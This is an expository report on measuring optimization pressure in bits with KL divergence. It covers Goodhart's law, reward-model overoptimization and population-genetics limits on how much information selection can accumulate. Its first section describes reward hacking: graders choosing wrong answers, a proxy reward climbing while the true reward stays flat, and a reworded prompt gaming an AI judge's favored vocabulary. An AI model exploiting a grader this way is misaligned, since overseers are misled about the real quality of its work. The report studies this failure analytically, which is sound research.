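# Measuring optimization pressure in bits, and whether the measure predicts proxy failure

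## Proxies, targets and what a bit of selection means

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people select for in place of a target, the thing they want but cannot easily measure. Universities admit students on test scores because nobody can observe ability directly, and funders count citations although they care about good research. Light selection on a decent proxy usually improves the target too. Under heavy selection, the improvement can stop or turn into a loss. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

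Bits, a unit from information theory, give an exact measure of how "light" or "heavy" optimization pressure is. Population geneticists use them to describe how far natural selection moves a population away from what chance would produce. AI researchers use the same mathematics to describe how far training or sampling has pushed a model toward its proxy.

### One answer out of eight

Suppose a language model writes eight answers to a math problem, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this with a small math model from Alibaba on seven sets of problems. Their graders were process reward models, which score a solution step by step, and the team multiplied the step scores to get a score for the whole answer. On average, at least one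 of the eight answers was right for 74.7% of the problems, but the first three graders the team tried picked a right answer for only 64.4% to 65.5%. So on roughly one problem in ten, a wrong answer scored higher than an available right one. Taking the most common answer, with no grader, did slightly better, at 66.2%. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, report a larger gap for a more recent grader on logic problems, where at least one of the eight answers was right for 80.0% of the problems and the grader picked a right one for 61.5%.

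In this case the target, written V, is correctness: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proxy U is the grader's score, and the error is X = U − V. A wrong answer that scores 0.9 has an error of +0.9 and beats a right answer that scores 0.8, whose error is −0.2. Picking the highest score therefore favors both high V and high X, and we can't tell from the score alone which of them produced it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

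Every count of bits is relative to a baseline distribution, which is what would occur without selection. Here, the baseline is the range of answers the model writes, each with its usual frequency. If a weak model almost never gives an answer that a strong model gives every time, that answer is many bits away from the weak model's baseline and zero bits from the strong model's.

### Counting by halves

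One bit of selection means ranking a population by the proxy and keeping the top half. Each further halving adds one bit, so keeping the top 1 in 2^b takes b bits. Keeping the top eighth takes 3 bits, the top thousandth about 10, and the top millionth about 20. Selecting everything above a threshold in this way is called truncation selection.

Picking the best of eight random answers is slightly weaker selection than picking from the top eighth of everything the model could write, because about a third of the time none of the eight falls in that top eighth. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a formula by which best-of-n sampling applies at most 1.7 bits of selection for n = 8.

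Most training does not cut a population at a threshold. It makes some outputs more common and others rarer, and a more general measure has to cover that. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, does so as follows. For each outcome, divide its probability after selection by its probability before, and take the logarithm. Then average these logarithms over the outcomes as they occur after selection. With Q for the baseline distribution and P for the selected one,

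D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

If the baseline is a fair coin and selection leads to heads every time, the divergence is 1 bit, as the halving rule requires. If selection only raises heads from 50% to 75%, the divergence is 0.75 · log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 · log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits. If selection produced an outcome that the baseline never does, the divergence would be infinite, which is reasonable, since selection cannot pick an answer that is not in the pool.

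For truncation selection the sum reduces to a single term. Say the selector keeps a fraction α of the baseline. The survivors' probabilities must again add up to 1, so each survivor becomes 1/α times as likely as before. Discarded outcomes now have probability zero and drop out of the average. Every logarithm that remains equals log₂(1/α), and so does their average:

D = log₂(1/α) = −log₂ α.

With α = 1/8 this gives 3 bits again. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI states the same identity and treats KL divergence as a measure of "how much optimization we have done". Most AI papers use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, so 3 bits are about 2.08 nats.

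The formula contains neither U nor V. Keeping the top eighth of a set of distinct answers is 3 bits of selection whether the answers are ranked by the grader's score, by length or alphabetically. The number of bits measures how far the selected distribution is from the baseline, but not in which direction.

### Three different breakdowns

Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The better-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is the proxy in the vocabulary above. Neither statement covers what happens to the thing people wanted. Later authors have given at least three accounts of this, and a result about one often does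 not apply to the others.

**The correlation shrinks among the selected candidates.** El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the top fraction α of candidates by proxy and ask how well proxy and target still correlate within that group. If the target and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, proxy and target correlate at 0.71 over the whole population. Among the top eighth (3 bits), the correlation is 0.39 and the average target is 1.2 standard deviations above the baseline average. Among the top 1 in 1,024 (10 bits), the correlation falls to 0.25, but the average target rises to 2.4 standard deviations above baseline. The proxy is then poor at ranking the selected candidates against each other, though selecting on it still raises the average target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak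 and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case.

**The target stops rising.** More selection now raises only the proxy score. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal-reasoning models, reports a case in which the target never rose at all. The proxy rewarded surface features such as citations, legal vocabulary and length. Over about 15,000 scored outputs, it climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 and the answers grew by 87 words on average, while the true reward stayed around zero. Wahi describes a similar case in which a rewritten prompt raised the share of outputs that passed an AI judge's test of their stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The share rose because the new prompt used vocabulary the judge favored, and the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

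Overoptimization is the stretch in which the proxy still rises while the target falls. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 nats (some 14 bits) before the target began to fall. The proxy in that work was a reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences. Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold, and prove that for a family of methods that includes best-of-n, the target's curve has at most one turning point. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the name overstates the result, because the target may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and recover later, depending on how it relates to the proxy.

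A toy example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) is small enough to work through by hand. A model can give three answers:

| Answer | Baseline probability | Target V | Proxy U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

At baseline, the proxy correlates strongly with the target (0.88), and the average target value is 0.74. Truncation selection first drops B, which keeps 51% of the baseline (just under 1 bit of selection) and raises the average target value to 0.88. But the correlation between proxy and target across A and C is already −1, because C has the higher score and the lower target value. Dropping A as well brings the total to 5.6 bits and lowers the target value to 0.4, far below the baseline average. After the first bit, someone could accurately measure the correlation and call the proxy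 broken, while someone else accurately measured the average target value and was pleased with it.

Papers define the "strong" and "weak" forms of Goodhart's law differently. One example has a target between 0 and 1 and an independent error that follows a power law, so very large errors are rare but never negligible. As selection increases, the average target rises, peaks and falls back to its unselected level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this case "strong" because the correlation between proxy and target turns negative among the selected items. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it "weak" because they reserve "strong" for a target that falls to its minimum. Because the labels vary, it is safer to state whether the correlation has broken down, the target has stopped rising or its level has fallen.

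### Four causes, and the term "proxy failure"

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the phenomenon by cause instead of outcome, and their four types have become standard in writing on AI.

- Regressional Goodhart comes with every imperfect proxy. Candidates with very high scores usually owe part of the score to error, so their true value is lower than the score suggests.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region unlike the one where people observed the proxy working. Wind speed, for instance, changes with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer.
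- In causal Goodhart somebody acts on the system and cuts the link between proxy and target, as a teacher does who improves the class's results by altering the grades.
- Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent, with goals of its own, who responds to the fact that someone is selecting on the metric.

Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection in a fixed pool alone, which is the case a count of bits describes best. Regressional effects are also the mildest. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, where the proxy is the target plus normal noise, selected candidates fall short of their scores but are still better than unselected ones. Causal and adversarial effects are harder to describe in bits because the pool, or what a score means, changes during selection. A baseline taken before the change may then be the wrong one to count from.

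The rat bounty in Hanoi in 1902 is an example of the adversarial type. The French colonial government, afraid of plague, paid one cent for every rat's tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, rats without tails appeared in the streets, and some people began to breed rats for the bounty. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) open *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, with this story, and propose "proxy failure" as a common name for such cases in economics, ecology, neuroscience and AI. They model the term on "market failure" and use it for a divergence between proxy and goal, which need not be total. The philosopher Sven Neth uses the term more narrowly in *Against Proxy Optimization*, for cases where maximizing the proxy eventually lowers true utility. This report uses a sense between the two, in which a loss of correlation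 is not enough and more selection on the proxy must either stop raising the target or lower it.

### Two questions

Can bits measure how hard someone is optimizing a proxy? And does the number predict when the proxy will fail?

On the first, KL divergence has some of the right properties: it is zero when nothing has changed, it adds up over successive cuts, and it applies to breeding, sampling and training alike. Many authors adopt it without further argument. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), for example, treats a limit on KL divergence as a limit on "optimization pressure". OpenAI is more careful and warns that "not all nats are equal", since for small amounts of KL divergence, best-of-n sampling uses each nat more efficiently than reinforcement learning does.

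The second question is harder because the formula doesn't include the grader's error. In an extreme case given by Wahi, a grader that adds the same constant to every true score is wrong about every answer but ranks them all correctly, so selecting on its scores won't harm the target, however many bits are applied. Most real graders have less benign errors, and for them the safe number of bits seems to depend on how the grader was made. Aouad and colleagues study graders fitted to M comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model, the achievable gain in the target grows with the square root of the KL divergence only until the divergence reaches about the logarithm of M. Beyond that point, further pressure risks overoptimization. Ten bits could therefore be modest for a grader fitted to a lot of data but excessive for one fitted to little.

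## How much information natural selection can accumulate

Population geneticists have measured natural selection in bits since about 1960. For decades they disagreed on how many bits a species can gain in one generation, with estimates ranging from a fraction of a bit to about ten thousand. Much of the gap arose because they measured different things. Some measured how strongly selection acts within a generation, some how many genes it improves, and some how far it moves a population from what chance would have produced. Only the last of these is a KL divergence from a baseline distribution, and a population can undergo a great deal of selection without moving far from that baseline.

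### Kimura's conversion of deaths into bits

Variants of the same gene are called alleles. A better allele replaces a worse one only if individuals with the worse one die early or leave fewer offspring, and the species needs enough surplus offspring to make up the loss. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane called this loss the cost of natural selection. Kimura's *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population* (1995) reports Haldane's calculation that mammals, which have few young, cannot replace alleles much faster than one per 300 generations.

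The geneticist Motoo Kimura renamed Haldane's cost "substitutional load" and converted it into bits. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a set of genes would occur by chance. If 1 individual in 1,024 carries an allele, the population gains 10 bits when selection spreads it to everyone, because −log₂(1/1,024) = 10.

The cost of that replacement is easiest to work out for a species with one copy of each gene and a population so large that chance plays no part. Let p be the share of individuals with the better allele and s its advantage in growth rate. Then p rises by s·p(1 − p) per generation. Meanwhile the population's average growth rate falls short of the best type's by s(1 − p), which is the load. Dividing the load by the rise in p gives 1/p, and adding this up while p goes from its starting value p₀ to 1 gives a total load of ln(1/p₀). The information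 gained is log₂(1/p₀), which differs only by a factor of 1/ln 2. With L for the load per generation and H for the information gained per generation,

H = L / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L.

*Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (Kimura, 1960) gives this formula. The advantage s does not appear in it, so in a population without chance effects, the total genetic load is the same whether the replacement is slow or fast.

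Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, put the load at 0.199, which makes the gain 0.29 bits per generation. From this he estimated that the ancestors of today's higher animals had gained about 10⁸ bits (some 12 megabytes) since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago. He derived the load, rather than measuring it, from the hypothesis that mutation rates and the dominance of harmful genes evolve to minimize the total load, and he took Haldane's figure of one replacement per 300 generations as an input.

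### Worden's speed limit and Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Robert Worden, a researcher at University College London, published a similar limit in 1995, and he restates and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He measures information in an organism's observable traits (its phenotype) instead of in its DNA. If half of one species has blue eyes and half has brown, a related species with only blue eyes has one more bit of information for eye color. Narrowing the spread of body weights from ±10 kg to ±5 kg also adds one bit.

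If a mating pair has n offspring on average, Worden's limit on the long-term gain is about log₂(n/2) bits per generation, or 1 bit for four offspring. All organs and behaviors share this total, so any one of them typically gains only a small fraction of a bit. Worden's example is a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness, the expected number of offspring, by 20%. It can't appear all at once, because only about one individual in 10¹² would have it by chance. If it instead evolves in ten steps of 4 bits, each with a 2% advantage, the change in each step starts in about 1 individual in 16 and takes some 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten steps together take about 1,300 generations, for an average gain of 0.03 bits per generation.

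Worden allows for short bursts above the limit. For example, if moles had stopped growing eyes but kept the genes for them, their descendants could regain complete eyes in a few generations. He also concedes that his mathematics "were not rigorous".

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the speed limit to a wider audience in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). In his example, two parents have 16 children and two of the children survive to reproduce, which is 3 bits of selection. For mammals, he estimated roughly 1 bit per generation, shared by the entire gene pool.

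Yudkowsky then tried to calculate how large a genome this much selection could maintain. Copying errors change about one DNA base in 10⁸ per generation, and errors that have any effect are mostly harmful. In a stable population, selection has to remove harmful errors as fast as they arise. He relied on an old rule, "one mutation, one death". A severe mutation kills its first carrier, while one with a 0.01% risk of death may spread to 10,000 individuals before it kills one of them. Each mutation causes one death either way, so every base that matters needs the same amount of selection. By this reasoning, 1 bit of selection can protect about 10⁸ bases, which is 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base. That is about 3% of the 3 billion bases in the human genome, so nearly all the rest would have to be junk.

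### Why the simulations disagreed

Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check the argument, and the results contradicted it. In the program, each pair of parents had four children with a random mix of their genes, and the fitter half of all the children survived. At a mutation probability of 0.1 per gene, he expected the population to keep 10 useful genes, but it kept 20.

The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation to run faster and tried 1,000 individuals with 1,000 genes each, at mutation rates from 3% to 14%. The number of good genes rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate roughly quadrupled the number, rather than doubling it as Yudkowsky's argument implied. At a rate of 0.5%, about 947 of the 1,000 genes stayed good. For a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, the inverse square is 10¹⁶, far more than the 3 billion bases in the human genome, so the whole genome could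 be meaningful.

Another reader changed the program so that each child had only one parent. The population then kept 6 good genes at a mutation rate of 0.1, 12 or 13 at 0.05, and 27 at 0.025. Yudkowsky's proportions were therefore about right for asexual reproduction.

*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky's later summary of the discussion, identifies the mistake. Removing a mutation may require a death, but the same death can remove many others. If individuals carry N harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the worse half of the population carries about √N more than the better half. Removing the worse half therefore lowers the average by about √N, which leaves room for about √N new mutations per individual in every generation. A genome of G bases with mutation rate m receives mG new mutations. If the number selection can remove grows as √G, the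 two balance when G is around 1/m².

How much information natural selection can accumulate depends on recombination, the shuffling of two parents' genes in their offspring. Without recombination, offspring differ from their parent only by new mutations, and selection soon uses up the variation it acts on.

Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation and asked readers not to cite it. He still thought, more generally, that evolution has some speed limit and some bound on complexity, since nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. The simulations don't settle whether such limits exist, because they assume that the less fit half of every generation always dies, and natural selection is rarely so exact.

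### What MacKay counted

The physicist David MacKay had described the effect of sex in 1999, and commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed to his paper. MacKay modeled a genome as G bits, each either good or bad, and defined an individual's fitness as its number of good bits. In each generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. With recombination, it gains on the order of √G bits.

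A random genome of 10⁸ bits has 50 million good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000. The better half of a normal distribution averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean, so one round of selection adds about 4,000 good bits. Recombination then restores the spread, and the next round adds another 4,000.

MacKay attributed his disagreement with Worden to Worden's assumption that genes alone determine an individual's chance of having offspring, regardless of the competition. Worden dismisses this as irrelevant and raises two objections of his own. He argues first that MacKay never properly defined information, because a genome of G positions has the same capacity whichever bits are good. His second objection is that genes' contributions to fitness at the very least multiply rather than add, because a chain of chemical reactions fails if any of its enzymes doesn't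 work.

KL divergence can quantify the objection about information. Gaining 4,000 good bits across 10⁸ positions raises each position's chance of being good from 50% to 50.004%. For a small shift δ away from one half, the divergence is about 2δ²/ln 2 bits per position. Over all 10⁸ positions, the population gains only 0.46 bits of information.

Wei Dai noticed the same puzzle in a school test. A student has to answer 100 true-or-false questions on a subject she knows nothing about, and a friend who has seen the answer key can send her one bit. The friend uses it to tell her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer every time. That one bit raises her expected score from 50 to about 54.

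Over many generations, though, MacKay's population exceeds Worden's limit even when measured in KL divergence. The shift δ is proportional to the number of generations, and the divergence is proportional to δ², reaching about 4,600 bits after 100 generations. Halving a fixed pool 100 times would give only 100 bits, but recombination in MacKay's model keeps producing genomes that the earlier pool did not contain. The result depended on additive fitness, so it remained unclear whether real species could do anything similar.

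### Information in populations, genomes and traits

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a limit that doesn't require this assumption. They compare evolution with and without selection. Both versions include mutation and genetic drift, the random change in allele frequencies caused by a finite number of offspring. Rerunning each version many times under identical conditions would give a distribution for any variable. The information in that variable, written D, is the KL divergence of its distribution with selection from its neutral distribution, the one without selection.

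If selection determines n DNA bases exactly and leaves the others to chance, every rerun with selection ends with the same n bases, and the information is 2n bits. If selection only makes some bases more likely, each of those bases contributes less than 2 bits.

The authors apply this measure at three levels. X is the state of the population, that is, the share of individuals with each genotype (each version of the genome). G is the genotype of one individual drawn at random, and Z is that individual's phenotype. The information can only shrink from one level to the next:

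D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z).

Drawing an individual from the population takes X to G, and the genotype's development into an organism takes G to Z. Both steps work the same way with and without selection, so they can reduce the difference between the two distributions but cannot increase it.

Hledík and colleagues illustrate the inequality with a single gene in a population of 40, where allele A gives 5% higher fitness than allele a. Without selection, a random individual eventually has A half the time. With selection, A is more common but not universal, so D(G) stays below 1 bit. D(X) can exceed 1 bit because selection also affects how often the population contains both alleles. When mutation is frequent, a neutral population usually contains both, and selection can make this rare. D(Z) is the smallest of the three if the trait is noisy. The trait averages −1 for allele a and +1 for allele A, with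 a standard deviation of 1, so some individuals with allele a have trait values typical of allele A.

Because of this ordering, any upper limit on D(X) also applies to genomes and traits, and D(Z) is a lower limit on D(G) and D(X), which are hard to estimate for genomes with many genes. Biologists can measure some neutral trait distributions directly by putting random DNA sequences into yeast or bacteria and recording how strongly each one activates a gene.

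### The cost of selection and the limit on gain

For the cost of selection, Hledík and colleagues use another KL divergence:

C(x) = Σ x_g · w_g · log₂ w_g, summed over all genotypes g.

Here x is the current state of the population, and x_g is the share of individuals with genotype g. The relative fitness w_g is that genotype's expected number of offspring divided by the population average. A randomly drawn parent has genotype g with probability x_g without selection and x_g · w_g with selection. C measures how much these two distributions differ, in bits per parent.

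If only the better half reproduces, half the population has w = 2 and the rest has w = 0, so the cost of selection, C, is ½ · 2 · log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In Yudkowsky's family of 16, the surviving eighth has w = 8 and C is 3 bits. His "3 bits" were therefore a cost of selection, though he treated them as a limit on the gain. Under milder selection, with half the population 1% fitter than average and half 1% less fit, C is only 0.00007 bits. For weak selection, C is the variance of relative fitness divided by 2 ln 2. C cannot exceed the logarithm of the highest relative fitness in the population, so a species' reproductive capacity limits it.

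The theorem limits how much D(X) can grow in one generation:

D(X_{t+1}) − D(X_t) ≤ k · N · ⟨C⟩_t.

X_t is the population state in generation t, N is the number of individuals, and ⟨C⟩_t is the cost in that generation, averaged over the population's possible states. The factor k is the number of parents per offspring that selection acts on, which is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction. In an asexual population of 10,000 with the 1% differences above, the limit is about 0.7 bits per generation.

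The proof starts from the chain rule for KL divergence. For two variables, the joint divergence equals the divergence of one plus the average divergence of the other once the first is known. Applied to two successive generations, in both orders, this gives

D(X_t) + D(X_{t+1} | X_t) = D(X_{t+1}) + D(X_t | X_{t+1}).

The last term cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives an inequality:

D(X_{t+1}) − D(X_t) ≤ D(X_{t+1} | X_t).

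The right-hand side measures how much selection changes the next generation, given the present one. Control theorists call the same quantity the "KL cost of control" and use it to measure how strongly a controller alters the next step of a random system.

The last step is to relate this quantity to fitness. A new generation comes from kN draws of parents, and selection changes each draw by C(x) bits. The draws are independent, so their divergences add up to kN · C(x). Inheritance and mutation then follow the same rules in both versions of evolution, so they can't increase the total. Averaging over the possible states x completes the proof.

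This argument holds however fitness depends on genes, so Worden's objection to additive fitness doesn't affect it. But it gives only an upper limit, and a species may gain far less information.

### Why weak selection gets more for its cost

The proof leaves out the term D(X_t | X_{t+1}), which is the part of selection's effect that changed the path to a state without making the state more likely. This part can be most of the total. For example, in an asexual population of 100 where one individual carries a new allele A and no further mutations occur, drift alone eventually spreads A to everyone with probability 1/100 and otherwise eliminates it.

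If selection is so strong that only the carrier of A reproduces, A takes over in a single generation. C is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, per draw of a parent, which comes to 664 bits over 100 draws. Right after the takeover, D(X) is also 664 bits, because a neutral population would almost never go from one copy to 100 in one generation. But a neutral population has a 1% chance of reaching the same state eventually, so once it has had time to do so, D(X) is only 6.6 bits. The other 657 bits or so made the takeover faster, but the final state is the same as after a slow one.

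So strong selection retained 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost, while the theorem allows up to 100. When selection is weak, meaning that N times A's advantage s is well below 1, the yield approaches that maximum of N bits per unit of cost. Suppose a slight advantage raises A's chance of taking over from 1% to 2%. This gains only about 0.006 bits, but the cost is also tiny. When A does take over, drift raises its frequency much as it would have without selection, so little of the cost comes from the path it takes.

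Hledík and colleagues also calculated the best way for a selector to vary A's advantage over time. Selection should ease off once A is common, since A is then unlikely to disappear. This achieves the same chance of success with considerably less total selection, though never less than the theorem requires.

The older limits were so strict because they left out drift. In Kimura's calculation, an allele spreads only through selection, and the information gained equals the cost of selection up to a constant. Worden writes that his limit also covers finite populations, but Hledík and colleagues class his treatment as deterministic. His 40-bit example fits that description because the new variant grows by exactly 2% per generation. The new limit is higher by a factor of N.

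This weakens Worden's argument that human language must have been built mainly from older abilities. The human brain has been growing rapidly for about 2 million years, less than 1% of the time that animal brains have existed. Worden reasons that if selection can add only a few bits per generation to the whole body, at most a few percent of the brain's design can be new. His conclusion about language may still be true, but the speed limit alone no longer establishes it.

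Hledík and colleagues consider a sexual population of 10,000 with a cost of 0.03 bits per generation. The theorem allows a gain of 600 bits per generation, around 2,000 times Kimura's figure. At that rate, a million generations would be enough to specify 10% of the human genome, or 6 × 10⁸ bits. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore had a high cost, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier adaptations.

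The sum of the selection applied in each generation is therefore only an upper bound on how far the population ends up from the baseline. Adding up the updates in AI training can likewise overstate the total change, because later updates can undo the effect of earlier ones.

### The running cost of keeping information

With ongoing mutation, a population needs continued selection just to keep the information it has accumulated. If selection begins in a neutral population, D(X) rises over a period on the order of 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate per gene, and then levels off. After that, selection keeps removing new mutations but adds no further information.

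A comment under Yudkowsky's post contains a simple version of the problem. Suppose every digit in a long string of zeros and ones should be 0. At each step, someone corrects one wrong digit, and then two randomly chosen digits flip. In the long run, only three quarters of the digits are right. That amounts to 0.19 bits of information per digit, because a coin that lands heads 75% of the time has 0.81 bits of entropy, 0.19 less than a fair coin. If the corrections stop while the flips continue, the string drifts back to half zeros and half ones.

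Hledík and colleagues don't prove a general theorem about maintaining information, but they calculate the cost of selection for a single gene with two alleles. Under strong selection, the better allele is almost always present, so selection maintains close to 1 bit of information. A harmful mutation appears somewhere in the population with probability Nμ per generation, and removing it costs about 1/(N ln 2) bits. The average cost per generation is then μ/ln 2, so each unit of cost maintains about ln 2/μ bits. Apart from the constant, this matches the older estimate of about 1/μ, which Yudkowsky had also used.

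Under weak selection, and with rare mutations, the frequency of the better allele averages about Ns/2 above one half. By the formula for small shifts, that is N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits of information. The cost is about Nμs²/(2 ln 2) bits per generation. Dividing one by the other gives N/μ, roughly N times as much as strong selection can maintain for the same cost. When mutations are more common, a more accurate version is

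D(G) / ⟨C⟩ ≈ N / [μ(1 + 4Nμ)].

If Nμ is much larger than 1, this becomes 1/(4μ²), which is proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate. Wei Dai's simulations were in that range, with Nμ between 30 and 140. He counted good genes instead of measuring KL divergence, so the amounts aren't comparable, but the dependence on the mutation rate is the same.

One weakly selected gene contains very little information. To test whether the information in many such genes adds up, a simulation followed 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each. Every gene had a good and a bad allele, and each good allele multiplied fitness by 1.01, so Ns was 0.4. Offspring received a random mix of their two parents' genes, and each gene then mutated with probability 0.0005. The population started with about 500 good alleles per individual. It evolved for 5,000 generations and was then recorded for another 200,000.

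Selection maintained 88.0 bits of information in the phenotype, which here was the number of good alleles. That is 0.088 bits per gene, enough to keep the good allele at a frequency of about 67% instead of 50%. A single gene would be hard to distinguish from a neutral one. Over 1,000 genes, however, selection adds about 170 good alleles, and a neutral population would almost never have that many extra.

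The cost was 0.0012 bits per generation, so selection maintained about 71,000 bits per unit of cost. The formula for weak selection predicts 74,000, and the one for strong selection about 1,400. Over the 200,000 recorded generations, the cost totaled about 240 bits per parent drawn, or about 19,000 after multiplying by kN = 80 as in the theorem, but the population still had the same 88 bits at the end.

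These results depend on favorable conditions. The genes in the simulation had independent, multiplicative effects on fitness. This is closer to what Worden asked for than MacKay's sum, but it leaves out the cases Worden considered most important, such as an eye that fails if one part is faulty. Sexual recombination also matters. In a larger simulation with 10,000 genes, populations without it maintained less information for the same amount of selection, and Hledík and colleagues cite a proof that such populations cannot keep more than about ln(N)/μ bits, however much selection they undergo.

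Even with recombination, the population maintained less information under extremely strong selection than under moderate selection. When selection exceeded about 0.1 bits per generation, genes began to interfere with one another, and a good allele could disappear just because it was in the same individual as several bad ones.

We still don't know how much information a real genome contains. For typical species, N/μ is much larger than the genome, so mutation alone would not prevent weak selection from maintaining information throughout it. Less than 15% of the human genome shows detectable selection. Hledík and colleagues point out that those regions probably contain less than the maximum of 2 bits per base, since different sequences can often do the same job. They add that the rest of the genome could contain a considerable amount of information in total, spread too thinly to detect at any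 one position.

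## Measuring optimization by how improbable its result is

The biologists' measure compares two distributions and counts every difference between them, whether or not anyone wanted it. AI theorists have often looked for something narrower: a score for a single result, such as a finished design or a won game, that counts only movement in the desired direction. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one. Rank all possible outcomes by the optimizer's preferences. Then find the probability, under the baseline distribution, of an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred. The negative logarithm of that probability is the optimization power in bits:

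OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, without optimization).

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the optimizer achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least as well by chance is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. This is the formula for truncation selection again, with the cut placed at the outcome that occurred. Scores for unrelated problems add up, so a result in the top quarter on one problem (2 bits) and in the top eighth on another (3 bits) has a joint probability of 1/32, or 5 bits.

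Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate the number exactly for most real problems. He offered it as an ideal for judging practical methods, much as statisticians use exact Bayesian updating.

### Two counts for the same optimizer

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth instead counts bits using the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes with the optimizer and the distribution without it, as Hledík and colleagues do for genetic information. In his example, tipping and shaking a box moves a marble that could have been in any of 16 slots into one of the four at the bottom, which counts as 2 bits of optimization.

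With eight equally likely outcomes, the two measures agree in some cases and differ in others. The middle column gives the average score where the result varies.

| What happens | Yudkowsky's measure | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best outcome | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| The best or second best, equally often | 2.5 bits | 2 bits |
| Always the second best | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Always the worst | 0 bits | 3 bits |
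| All eight equally often (no optimizer) | 1.09 bits | 0 bits |

Since KL divergence ignores preferences, it is 3 bits even when the worst outcome occurs every time. Yudkowsky's measure accounts for preferences, but it averages more than one bit even when nobody is optimizing, since luck alone produces some good outcomes.

KL divergence can also be large when the distribution doesn't narrow. Moving a normal distribution up by five standard deviations without changing its width gives 18 bits. One of Wentworth's readers doubted that this should count as optimization.

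Yudkowsky's measure is useful for studying proxies because it can use either the proxy's ranking or the target's. In the three-answer example from the first section, the heaviest selection always produced answer C, which makes up 2% of the baseline. C has the highest proxy score, so the measure gives 5.6 bits when answers are ranked by the proxy. It gives 0 bits when they are ranked by the target, because C is then the worst answer. The KL divergence, also 5.6 bits, does not show that the selected answer is the worst by the target. Computing the target-based value requires knowing the target, in which case no proxy would be needed.

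### Objections to Yudkowsky's measure

The most serious objection is that the measure depends on the choice of baseline. A program might rank smaller numbers as better and print 0. If the printer can print any number of up to ten digits, and the baseline treats them all as equally likely, the result counts as 33 bits of optimization. With a twenty-digit printer it counts as 66 bits, though the task is no harder.

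*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott, 2023) reviews this and other measures. In the comments, a reader raised the related problem that someone who completely understands an optimizer is never surprised by what it does, so nothing would count as optimized for that person. The researcher Alex Altair replied that the relevant probability is the one you would assign if you believed no optimizer was present, regardless of what you actually expect.

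That answers the objection, but someone still has to construct this imaginary world. In one of Yudkowsky's favorite examples, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and he can predict the arrival but none of the turns. A natural baseline has the friend turning at random at every intersection. Building it requires already knowing that the friend is the optimizer, then removing the friend's aims while leaving the car and the roads unchanged. The measure is therefore better at scoring a known optimizer than at finding an unknown one. Another of MacDermott's readers thought that choosing the default distribution was basically the entire problem, since it determines which tasks count as hard. For example, getting a taco is much harder in a desert than in Berkeley.

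People may also use a baseline without noticing it. Yudkowsky pointed out that a solution any human would see at once feels as if it took no optimization, although a chimpanzee might never find it. He thought people said that AI had made no progress partly because they were measuring from human common sense instead of from random noise.

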